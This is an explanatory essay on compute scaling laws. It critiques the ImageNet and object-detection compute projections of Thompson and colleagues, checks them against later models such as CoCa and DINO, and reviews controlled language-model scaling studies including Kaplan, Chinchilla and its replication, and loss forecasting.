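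Many of the compute figures are estimates. Thompson and colleagues report that papers often omit the training time or give it imprecisely, and rarely state the numerical precision of the hardware. Some authors also confuse multiply-adds with single operations. A multiply-add is one multiplication plus one addition, so this mistake changes the count by a factor of two. When Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate compute from training time and chip speed, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed.

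Random errors of this kind flatten the line. Suppose a paper overstates its compute by a factor of ten. Its point moves to the right on the chart, but its error rate stays the same. Understated figures move points to the left. The points spread out horizontally and not vertically, so the best-fitting line becomes less steep:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true log compute and N is the variance of the mistakes in it. The compute exponent therefore comes out too high by the same factor.

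In the 2020 data, V + N was about 0.6. If the compute figures were typically off by a factor of two, N would be 0.09 and the true exponent would be about 7.7 instead of 9. If they were off by a factor of three, the exponent would be about 5.6, and halving the error would take about 50 times the compute instead of 500. Nobody has measured how large the mistakes in the compute figures were.

Random mistakes in the compute figures don't bias the regression that predicts compute from error, because they only add scatter to the quantity it predicts. Running the regression in both directions therefore gives limits on the true exponent. If all the scatter came from such mistakes, the exponent would be 3.9 in the 2020 data and 8.7 in the 2022 data. If the compute figures were exact and the scatter came from design differences unrelated to compute, it would be about 9 and about 12. With a mixture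 of the two, it would lie in between. The two ranges barely overlap, so random mistakes alone can hardly explain why the exponent rose between versions.

When gaps are filled with estimates from another regression, any mistake in that regression affects all the estimates at once, though the estimates don't necessarily flatten the line. About two-thirds of the 104 hardware-burden figures for ImageNet in 2022 were converted from training operations, using a relation fitted to the 11 models for which both were known. The researchers used the same ImageNet relation to fill gaps in the object-detection data.

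### Which models enter the data

Researchers' reasons for publishing a model often depend on how large it is. A small network is worth a paper if it is unusually accurate for its size. If ordinary small networks go unpublished, the left end of the line is too low, which makes the slope too flat and the exponent too high. A very large network that is no better than its predecessors may also go unpublished, which lowers the right end of the line and makes the exponent too low. Both kinds of selection are plausible, and we can't tell from the published models alone which was stronger.

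Analysts then make their own selection. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three of the best models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older models because they considered the reported results unreliable and newer software might have improved them. They also excluded models from neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs, because they expected these models to scale differently. Thompson and colleagues kept such models and counted the search as part of the training compute, which can greatly increase a model's total compute without changing its error rate.

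Mertens and colleagues show how much the choice of models can matter. Across all 809 language models, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. Among the 122 models from major developers, the factor was 3.0 for the half trained with less compute and 1.6 for the half trained with more. If one straight line described all the models, both halves would have about the same slope. The slopes are uncertain because each half has only 61 models, but a forecast for the largest models would differ greatly depending on which slope it used.

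The number of models can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Papers often present several sizes of the same design, and these tend to fall on the same side of the line. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if these models were unrelated, so they come out too small. Mertens and colleagues allowed for this by grouping models by developer when they calculated their standard errors.

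### Different models are not an experiment

Published models differ in design, training images and team as well as compute, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of compute than training runs that change only the scale. The writer Gwern raised this objection in July 2020, in the comments on an Alignment Forum post titled *preprint the computational limits of deep learning*. Gwern was amazed that the researchers had ignored a whole literature of controlled scaling experiments in favor of "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". The 2022 revision discusses such experiments and defends the comparison across models. Gwern remained unimpressed but acknowledged that the revision at least addressed the earlier work.

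Thompson and colleagues argue that an experiment covers only the designs the experimenters chose to train, so it misses innovations made elsewhere. They also argue that a steep slope within one family of models can be misleading. If a leading model became useless when trained with one fewer operation, it would appear to scale extremely well, but only because the version with less training was so bad.

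Their main example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers with an exponent of only 5.3. If that trend continued up to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models at the time, a NASNet would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the best actual model. No NASNet had reached that error rate, so Thompson and colleagues concluded that the family probably doesn't scale that well. EfficientNet, another family, stayed close to the best models at most levels of compute, and its exponent of 12.3 was almost the same as the field's.

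The argument about small models is sound, but the missing NASNet is weak evidence, because its absence doesn't show that anyone trained one that large and saw it fall short. The gap between 5.3 and 12 may also have other causes. The extrapolation has no error floor, so it would become too optimistic at low error rates even if the family scaled well. Researchers who compare models within one family also count compute the same way for all of them, which avoids much of the flattening that mistakes in those counts cause in a mixed collection.

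Differences between models remain large even after adjusting for who built them and when. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the major developers' language models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute to reach a given test score than those at the 10th. If the more efficient designs are more common among large models, or among small ones, the fitted slope changes even though the effect of compute does not. Controlled training runs avoid this problem by using the same recipe at every scale, but their results apply only to that recipe.

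## The 2020 projections compared with what happened

Thompson and colleagues used their fits to estimate how much compute and money lower error rates would take. For each benchmark they chose two targets well below the best error rate of the time, then calculated the cost of a training run under a power law and under a steeper, exponential equation. Thompson and colleagues gave the compute in gigaflops, meaning a total of billions of operations and not a speed, so 10^14 gigaflops is 10^23 FLOP. These are their figures for ImageNet and for MS COCO, the object-detection benchmark:

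| Benchmark | Error rate | Gigaflops, power law | Cost, power law | Gigaflops, exponential | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10^14 | $10^6 | 10^14 | $10^6 |
| ImageNet | 5% | 10^19 | $10^11 | 10^27 | $10^19 |
| ImageNet | 1% | 10^28 | $10^20 | 10^120 | $10^112 |
| MS COCO | 46.7% (best in 2020) | 10^14 | $10^6 | 10^15 | $10^7 |
| MS COCO | 30% | 10^23 | $10^15 | 10^29 | $10^21 |
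| MS COCO | 10% | 10^44 | $10^36 | 10^107 | $10^99 |

Every target on this list required far more computation than any laboratory had used to train a model. The lowest requirement was 10^28 FLOP, which the power law gives for 5% error on ImageNet. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put the largest training runs of early 2024 at 10^25 FLOP or somewhat more.

### Where the 100,000-fold increase comes from

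Going from 11.5% to 5% error on ImageNet multiplies the compute by 100,000 in the power-law column. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Thompson and colleagues gave the ninth power first and the 10^19 gigaflops soon afterwards, as an estimate from their cost-performance curve. Readers would naturally assume that the second number follows from the first, but it doesn't. The error rate falls by a factor of 11.5/5, or 2.3, and

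2.3^9 ≈ 1,800

2.3^14 ≈ 116,000

The projection therefore comes from the other ImageNet regression, on hardware burden, which has an exponent of about 14. With an exponent of nine, the same calculation would have put the cost of a model with a 5% error rate at about $2 billion instead of $100 billion.

Hardware burden was the right choice for a cost estimate, because it measures training compute. But with only 13 models in the fit, the exponent could plausibly be between 9 and 30, so reaching 5% error could take anywhere from about 2,000 to about 70 billion times as much compute. The projection table gives single powers of ten without intervals, which makes them look much more certain than they are.

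### Power law and exponential

With an exponent of 14, the power law multiplies compute by about 16,000 for every halving of the error. In the exponential equation behind the projections, performance (1/E) rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows tenfold:

1/E = −4.15 + 0.87 × log10 C

with C in gigaflops. The paper labels the left side "error rate", but only 1/E reproduces the numbers in the projection table. Each extra unit of performance multiplies compute by about 14. Going from 20% to 10% error adds five units and takes about 560,000 times the compute. Going from 10% to 5% adds ten units and takes about 300 billion times.

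The 13 models can't show which equation is right. R-squared is 45% for the power law and 48% for the exponential, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Between 10^10 and 10^14 gigaflops, the two equations' predicted error rates differ by at most about three percentage points. The models' actual error rates typically differ from the power law's predictions by a factor of 1.3, so a model with a predicted error rate of 18% could easily have one of 14% or 23%.

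The equations agree over this range because they are about equally steep there. At 20% error, the exponential equation behaves like a power law with an exponent of 13. That equivalent exponent grows in proportion to performance, reaching 23 at 11.5% error, 53 at 5% and 265 at 1%, while the power law's exponent stays at 14. Most of the difference between 10^28 and 10^120 gigaflops therefore comes from error rates for which nobody had data.

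Thompson and colleagues also used "exponential" for their alternative equation for operations per pass, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error rate by six percentage points. This equation fits the 51 models nearly as well as the power law does, but it predicts lower error rates at large scale. It reaches 1% error at 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, while the power law reaches that rate at about 35 trillion times. Beyond about 150,000 times, it gives negative error rates. The choice of equation can therefore change a projection by many orders of magnitude in either direction while barely affecting the quality of the fit.

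### ImageNet after 2020

The best error rate soon fell well below 11.5%. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 9.0% for an image-and-text model trained at Google. The 2020 hardware-burden fit implies that going from 11.5% to 9.0% takes 31 times the compute, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ninth power implies 9 times the compute, and the exponential equation implies 600 times.

The CoCa paper doesn't state the total training compute, but it contains enough detail for an estimate. The part of the model that processes images has about 1 billion parameters and divides each picture into 256 pieces, which play the role of tokens. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 65,536 image-text pairs in each, or about 33 billion pairs, counting repeats. With the usual six operations per parameter per token, the image part took

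6 × 10^9 × 256 × 3.3 × 10^10 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

The text part and a final round of training on higher-resolution images bring the total to roughly 10^23 FLOP, about what the 2020 projection table gives for 11.5% error.

Yu and colleagues trained CoCa on 2,048 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about five days, or about 10,000 chip-days, not counting the final round. Noisy Student took about 6,000 chip-days on the previous generation of chips. For CoCa to have used 31 times as much compute, each newer chip would have had to do about 18 times as much work per day as an older one.

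The gap narrows when CoCa's compute is converted to hardware burden, which counts chips at their full rated speed. Rahman and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve 30% to 50% of that speed, which would put CoCa's hardware burden at perhaps two or three times 10^23 FLOP. CoCa therefore reached 9.0% error with between a thirtieth and a tenth of the compute that the fitted line predicts.

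A gap of this size is not strong evidence against the line. Models typically deviated from the line by a factor of 1.3 in error rate, which corresponds to a factor of about 35 in compute when the exponent is 14, so many models in the original sample were just as far from it. Better methods also explain part of the gap. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of progress was worth ten times the compute, which makes the two and a half years between Noisy Student and CoCa worth about seven times. But anyone who had used the 2020 curve to budget for a classifier with a 9% error rate would have set aside far too much.

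Meta Pseudo Labels, another Google classifier, is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same network design as Noisy Student, EfficientNet-L2. According to the 2022 revision by Thompson and colleagues, it was trained for 11 days on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 1,000 chips. Noisy Student was trained for six days, a little over half as long, on about as many chips. Meta Pseudo Labels had an error rate of 9.8%, which would require about nine times the compute under the hardware-burden fit. Much of the improvement must have come from how its developers trained the network.

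The *IEEE Spectrum* article also included a chart that extended the yearly trend in error rates to 5% in 2025. There is little sign that any model reached that rate. In June 2026 a community leaderboard page, Codesota's *CoCa (ViT-G/14)*, still ranked CoCa first on ImageNet with its 2022 score. The ranking covers only ten models, so it doesn't prove that CoCa holds the record, but a classifier with 5% error would have been hard to overlook.

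### Object detection

The projections for object detection failed much more clearly. The error (100 minus average precision) was 46.7% in 2020, and *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 36.7%. With an exponent of 50, that improvement requires about 170,000 times as much compute. The projection table implies an unrounded exponent nearer 45, which would still require about 50,000 times as much. Starting from the table's 10^23 FLOP, DINO should have needed between 5 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

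Zhang and colleagues trained their largest detector on 64 Nvidia A100 processors, with 26 passes through about 1.8 million images, and then adapted it to MS COCO on 16 processors. They don't say how long this took, but their small version took 55 minutes on eight processors for one pass through MS COCO's 118,000 training images. At that speed, the main training run would take about 120 processor-days. If the large version was five times slower, the whole job took roughly 650 processor-days. At the full rated speed of an A100, about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, that is less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

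This estimate could be off by a large factor without changing the conclusion. If all 64 processors had run at full speed for a year, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, still thousands of times less than the projection. The network that DINO uses to extract features from images was trained earlier on 14 million images, but that training can't make up the difference either.

Most of DINO's advantage came from its design. During training, the detector receives the correct boxes around objects with small errors added and has to restore them. It also receives boxes with larger errors and has to reject them. This teaches it not to report the same object several times. Zhang and colleagues compared detectors that used the same feature extractor and the same 12 passes through the training data:

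| Detector | Billions of operations per image | Average precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 207 | 37.9 | 62.1% |
| DN-Deformable-DETR | 265 | 43.4 | 56.6% |
| DINO (four-scale version) | 279 | 49.0 | 51.0% |

DINO used about a third more operations per image than Faster R-CNN. With an exponent of 50, the drop in error from Faster R-CNN to DINO would take about 19,000 times the compute.

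DINO's closest rivals used far more resources and scored slightly lower. SwinV2-G had 3 billion parameters to DINO's 218 million and scored 63.1 to DINO's 63.3. Florence scored 62.4 after pre-training on 900 million images, more than 60 times as many as DINO's feature extractor had seen. When models that differ this much in resources have nearly the same score, a line fitted through them will be almost flat, which implies an enormous compute exponent. The 2020 fit for object detection had an R-squared of only 29%, so its exponent of 50 probably reflected the weak relationship between compute and performance more than the amount of compute that progress required.

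### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The targets may also have been out of reach because some ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous, a problem unrelated to compute. ImageNet's creators collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. The benchmark accepts only one label per photograph, so a classifier that identifies the object correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong. If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk, both of which are ImageNet classes, a classifier that answers "desk" is marked wrong if the label is "laptop".

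Because of both problems, even a perfect recognizer would have an error rate above zero. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the labels are wrong and another 6% of the photographs have two equally good labels. A perfect recognizer would be marked wrong on the 2% and on half of the 6%, for an error rate of 5%. Under these assumptions, the easier of the two ImageNet targets, 5%, would be the best possible score, and the 1% target would be impossible.

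Noisy Student's results are consistent with much ambiguity. Its first answer matched the label for 88.4% of the images, and its first five answers included the label for 98.7%. So in nearly nine out of ten of its errors, the label was its second to fifth choice. Some of these errors were surely genuine confusion between similar classes, such as related breeds of dog, and the scores alone can't distinguish them from errors due to ambiguity.

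The best scores have also bunched together. Yu and colleagues list six systems from different teams and with different designs, all between 90.1% and 91.0% accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the top and bottom scores differ by about 450 images, and CoCa leads the runners-up by about 50. A floor on the error rate would produce this pattern, but so would a power law with a high exponent. With an exponent of 14, going from 90.1% to 91.0% takes nearly four times the compute.

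A fit without a floor underestimates the compute needed to reach an error rate close to the floor. If the floor is 4% and the true curve is as steep as the 2020 fit at 20% error, the part of the error above the floor has an exponent of 11.2 instead of 14. Cutting the total error from 11.5% to 5% means shrinking that part from 7.5 percentage points to 1, which takes 7.5^11.2, or about 6 billion, times the compute. The fit without a floor gives 100,000 times. The exponential equation also becomes steeper as the error falls, so it can resemble a curve approaching a floor, but it has no floor.

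Models can sometimes get below such error floors, as they have in question answering. Human answers to the SQuAD benchmark scored 91.2% on the measure that gives partial credit, an error of 8.8%. The best system in 2020 had an error of 4.6%, and Thompson and colleagues set targets of 2% and 1%. A model can do better than people on such a test by learning the habits of those who wrote the reference answers. An ImageNet classifier might likewise learn which label the workers usually chose for a laptop on a desk. Below a certain error rate, further improvement may reflect better imitation of the labellers rather than better recognition.

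On MS COCO, reaching the 10% error target depended more on placing boxes precisely than on finding objects. The score averages results over ten overlap thresholds for box placement, from 50% to 95%, so a detector that was perfect at the nine lower thresholds and always failed at the highest would have an error of exactly 10%.

### The revised projections and the authors' expectations

The 2022 revision has a new projection table. Here are both sets of figures, converted to FLOP:

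| Target | Power law, 2020 | Power law, 2022 | Exponential, 2020 | Exponential, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | 10^28 | 10^26 | 10^36 | 10^30 |
| ImageNet, 1% error | 10^37 | 10^33 | 10^129 | 10^92 |
| MS COCO, 30% error | 10^32 | 10^23 | 10^38 | 10^24 |
| MS COCO, 10% error | 10^53 | 10^31 | 10^116 | 10^49 |

In two years, the estimated cost of an ImageNet classifier with 5% error fell from $100 billion to $1 billion. The estimate for 30% error on MS COCO fell from a quadrillion dollars to a million. This billionfold drop came mainly from the fitted exponent for object detection, which fell from about 50 to 16, rather than from cheaper computers.

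The revision again bases its ImageNet projection on hardware burden. Thompson and colleagues write that going from 9% to 5% error would take another 567 times the compute, which matches the hardware-burden exponent of 10.8. Their text gives an exponent of 12.5, which would mean about 1,550 times the compute.

In both versions, Thompson and colleagues wrote that they did not expect anyone to reach the targets this way, because it would cost too much. They called for better hardware, better algorithms or a different kind of machine learning, and DINO is a good example of the progress they wanted.

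Thompson and colleagues' argument is hard to refute, because it fits both a failure to reach 5%, which they warned would be costly, and a success achieved cheaply through the better methods they called for. Their 2020 projections for smaller improvements are easier to check, and these were too pessimistic, by a factor of ten or more for CoCa and several hundred thousand for DINO. They were right that efficiency would have to improve, but they underestimated how much of the next improvement could come from efficiency.

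They also wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that researchers facing such costs might abandon these problems. Something like this happened, although the cost of compute was not the obstacle. Developers were paying for enormous training runs, but mostly to train language models. Rahman and colleagues expected the largest AI models to pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024, the amount the revised power law gives for 5% error on ImageNet. Of the 81 large models in their survey, 69 were language models, and only one vision model that doesn't generate images, ViT-22B, came near the largest training runs.

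## Scaling laws from controlled language-model training runs

Developers of language models usually measure scaling by training a series of models themselves. They change only the number of parameters and the amount of text, and with them the compute, so the results scatter far less than those of published ImageNet models. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two series of controlled runs in which the standard formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss, compared with 43% of the variation in log error in the 2020 ImageNet fit.

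### The first controlled experiments

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran one of the first broad sets of such experiments. For each task, they took samples of the training data, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each sample. The project took roughly 50 years of processor time.

Their word-prediction results illustrate how a better architecture can lower the error curve without changing its slope. They trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, two designs that read text one word at a time, and for both, the loss scaled with the amount of training data raised to almost exactly the same power, −0.0656. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, but improved at the same rate with more data. This pattern doesn't hold for every pair of designs, since the Transformer's advantage over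 the LSTM grows with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did but predicted later tokens less well, which may contribute to the difference.

Hestness and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the ImageNet comparison. They trained ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, on between 1 and 800 images per class. Above about 25 images per class, the top-1 error rate fell as the −0.309 power of the number of images, and the best model size grew as the 0.573 power. Halving the error therefore took 9.4 times the images and 3.6 times the parameters. If the work per image grows in proportion to the parameters, halving the error took about 34 times the training compute, which corresponds to a compute exponent of 5.1.

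This is far below the 500 times of the ninth-power fit, and much of the gap is probably due to the data. Hestness and colleagues started with small samples of ImageNet, so they could give their larger models more images. Most researchers competing on the benchmark already trained on all of its images and had to use additional compute in less productive ways.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained Transformer language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers, on data sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as the 0.076 power of the number of parameters when data were plentiful, and as the 0.095 power of the amount of data when the model was large. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss fell as the 0.050 power of training compute. This means that reducing the loss by some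 factor takes that factor to the twentieth power more compute, the relationship Toby Ord later publicized. If every model processed the same number of tokens per training step, the exponent was 0.057, which corresponds to about a 17.5th power. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using 0.050 for predictions because it is based on a number of tokens per step that uses compute more efficiently.

In the equations of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss keeps falling toward zero as scale increases. They knew that it had to level off eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their runs. When they extended their fits to larger scales, however, they found a contradiction. They recommended using most of any added compute for larger models, so the amount of text grew slowly. Beyond about 10^24 FLOP, the compute law predicted a loss below the minimum that the data law gave for that much text. The two laws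 crossed at a loss of about 1.7, which they suggested might be a rough estimate of where the loss levels off. They warned that the numbers at the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Equal-compute curves and the loss formula

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

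In one analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, with the number of training tokens determined by the budget and the model size. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the minimum, then fitted a power law to the nine minimums. The best model size grew as the 0.49 power of compute and the best number of tokens as the 0.51 power, so both should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

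Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training. Developers normally lower it gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all run lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that losses measured partway through such a run are too high, which makes short training look worse than it is. In a test at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one with 4.74 billion, the size chosen by following the earlier advice. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

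To predict the loss for any combination of size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is now the floor, not the error rate as in the ImageNet equations. The second term is the additional loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the additional loss from training it on a limited amount of text. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or 1.92, so nearly nine-tenths of it is floor.

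Taking logarithms doesn't make the formula linear, so ordinary linear regression can't estimate it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five unknowns numerically, bringing the predicted log losses as close as possible to the measured ones. They scored each gap with the Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small gaps but only in proportion to large ones, and set the boundary between small and large at about 0.1% of the loss. A run that misses the curve by 1% then counts 19 times as much as one that misses by 0.1%, compared with 100 times under least squares. With a higher boundary, the fit followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

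An optimizer can get stuck on values that beat their immediate neighbors but aren't the best overall, so Hoffmann and colleagues started it from each of 4,500 combinations of values on a grid and kept the best result. To measure uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, repeating the fit 100 times on a random 80% of the runs each time. They took the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results as an 80% interval.

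### The replication

The formula's results differed somewhat from those of Hoffmann and colleagues' other analyses. It implied that the best model size grows as the 0.46 power of compute, with a bootstrap interval of only 0.454 to 0.455. At Chinchilla's scale, the optimal ratio under the formula was about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated this at Epoch AI. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the paper's PDF. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out the five runs with the least text per parameter, which the formula fitted badly, and estimated the same equation again:

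Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Refitted: L = 1.8172 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2,085.4/D^0.3658

The original values here come from comments in the paper's source file. The paper printed the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28. Because D is so large, rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. This rounding caused most of the printed formula's poor fit.

The unrounded formula still fitted significantly worse than the new one. Hoffmann's team confirmed that they had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them, and the smaller numbers had made the optimizer stop too early. The same mistake made the intervals too narrow. In each bootstrap sample the values barely moved from where they started, so the 100 results were almost identical. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a valid interval that narrow would have required about 600,000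 training runs.

The refitted formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, so the replication corrected the equation but supported the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds when details of the analysis change. The ratio is still quite uncertain for larger models, since at 10^26 FLOP the refitted curve is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

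### Why one study gives a twentieth power and another a sixth

The loss formula can be converted into a compute exponent. To halve the excess over the floor, it is enough to halve both of the other terms. That takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of

2^(1/α + 1/β)

and the compute exponent is 1/α + 1/β. This is also the cheapest way to do it if the model started with the best balance of size and data, because the best balance keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio. In other notation, the excess falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β).

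The original values give a compute exponent of 1/0.3392 + 1/0.2849, or about 6.5, and the refitted ones give about 5.6. If the errors in the two refitted exponents are independent, the published standard errors of 0.02 put the compute exponent between roughly 5.2 and 6.0. Including the five omitted runs lowers the estimate to about 5.1, so even in controlled experiments a few unusual runs can shift the estimate by as much as the reported uncertainty.

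| Fit | Quantity | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 language-model fit | Total loss | 20 | about 1 million times |
| Same curve, minus a floor of 1.7 | Excess loss | about 8.4 | about 340 times |
| 2022 formula, unrounded | Excess loss | 6.5 | about 88 times |
| 2024 refit | Excess loss | 5.6 | about 49 times |
| Same curve, straight line without a floor | Total loss | about 19 | about 640,000 times |

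The second and last rows show how much of the gap comes from the floor. The crossing point gives a rough estimate of 1.7 for the floor, and subtracting this from the 2020 curve lowers its exponent from 20 to about 8.4 between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. Conversely, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss, including the floor, of 2.93 at 10^19 FLOP and 2.31 at 10^21. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of about 19.

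The 2020 power law predicts losses of 2.96 and 2.35 at the same two budgets. The close agreement is partly luck, because the studies used different texts and counted compute differently. Still, the twentieth power and the 5.6th power describe nearly the same curve over this range. At 10^25 FLOP, far beyond this range, the 2020 law predicts a loss of 1.48 and the refitted formula predicts 1.91. The refitted formula has a minimum loss of 1.82, so under that formula no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.48 or halve it from 2.93.

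The ninth-power fit for ImageNet also has no floor, so the closest comparison here is the twentieth power. The 5.6 therefore doesn't show that language models need less compute to improve than image classifiers do. With an ImageNet floor of 5%, for example, a compute exponent of 9 at a 20% error rate would correspond to 6.75 for the error above the floor. Even then, the two exponents would describe different quantities, and the exponent can depend on which quantity is measured. In the ResNet experiments by Hestness and colleagues, the top-1 error fell as the 0.309 power of the data and the top-5 error as the 0.488 power for the same models.

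### Predicting larger runs

A team that fits a scaling law to its own controlled runs can test the fit by training a larger model, which is harder to do with a fit to a survey of published models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a test. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their losses on its own computer code, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law plus a floor to the results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, without looking at any partial results. The prediction was accurate, although OpenAI showed this only on a chart and didn't publish the size of the error or the amount of compute.

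A more recent forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model in the Delphi series, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from the open research community Marin. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP to train, 300 times as much compute as the forecast required. Marin registered the forecast in advance, so it couldn't have picked the best of many fits afterwards.

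According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, 300 times the compute lowers the loss by about 16% at a similar scale, so Marin's 0.2% error is very small compared with the change it had to predict. That error is equivalent to about 11% in compute, whereas the ImageNet projections of 2020 were off by a factor of ten or more.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same kind of law to models of particle collisions, using only runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The losses of five models trained later differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

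These forecasts depend on careful training at every scale. An earlier survey found that fits to small models were unreliable, but Lourie and colleagues found regular scaling even among models with a few million parameters, provided that researchers tune each one thoroughly. If the small models are badly tuned and the large ones well tuned, performance appears to improve faster with scale than it really does.

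### How much the data leave open

A curve can forecast accurately even when other curves fit the same runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for such alternatives in *Ambiguous Fits*. For an artificial data set, they found two curves whose fitting penalties were within 1% of the best possible. When they extended both to 300 times the compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75.

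To be sure of finding the lowest possible penalty, they divided the range of possible parameter values into boxes. For each box, they calculated a lower bound on the penalty of any curve inside it. They discarded the box if this bound was higher than the lowest penalty already found, and otherwise split it into smaller boxes. The standard method, which searches from a grid of starting points, doesn't show how far its answer is from the minimum. On four real series of training runs, a grid of about the usual density gave penalties between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

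Mlodozeniec and Frei then tested how much curves could differ while fitting the data at least as well as the standard method's curve. They compared such curves for four series of training runs, including Chinchilla and Delphi. At 300 times the largest compute in each series, the curves disagreed about the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Some of this disagreement comes from imperfect optimization, and a better fit would reduce it. But they treated each measured loss as exact, although repeating a training run with different random choices would give a slightly different loss. Accounting for that variation would make the forecasts more uncertain.

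The forecast for Delphi could still be accurate because loss changes so slowly with compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 14-fold difference in compute around 10^23 FLOP changes the loss by only about 4%, and a 146-fold difference by about 6%.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* suggests that scaling laws may have fewer independent parameters than researchers usually assume. If so, forecasters could rule out some competing curves by fixing relations between the parameters in advance. But if a relation were wrong, the forecast would look more certain without being more accurate.

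The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. It adds the effects of size and data, so the benefit of a larger model is the same however much text it sees. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, tested this on 404 training runs from an earlier study and 134 of their own. In both sets, the formula was accurate for typical combinations of size and data but erred by up to several percent when one was very large relative to the other. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They allowed for this with one more exponent, k:

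L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k equal to 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They then fitted both equations to the smaller runs and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. For three models trained with about ten times the largest compute in their own grid, the average error fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7% with the new equation. On the Chinchilla curve, a 5% error in loss at that scale corresponds to a factor of five to ten in compute. For the seven largest models of the earlier study, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

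The additional exponent also affects the comparison with other compute exponents. Videau and colleagues estimated how quickly the benefit of more parameters shrinks as models grow, and how it depends on the amount of text. They did the same for the benefit of more text. If size and data grow equally, their rounded slopes imply a compute exponent of roughly 9 to 12 for the excess loss, not 5.6. This estimate is crude, because they used the slopes only to check whether size and data interact. Still, it shows that the exponent depends on which equation is fitted, even in well-controlled experiments.

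### Curves that bend

Every scaling curve bends at both ends of its power-law range, at one end because the model can only guess and at the other because it is nearing the lowest possible error. As of 2017, Hestness and colleagues had not reached that minimum on any real task.

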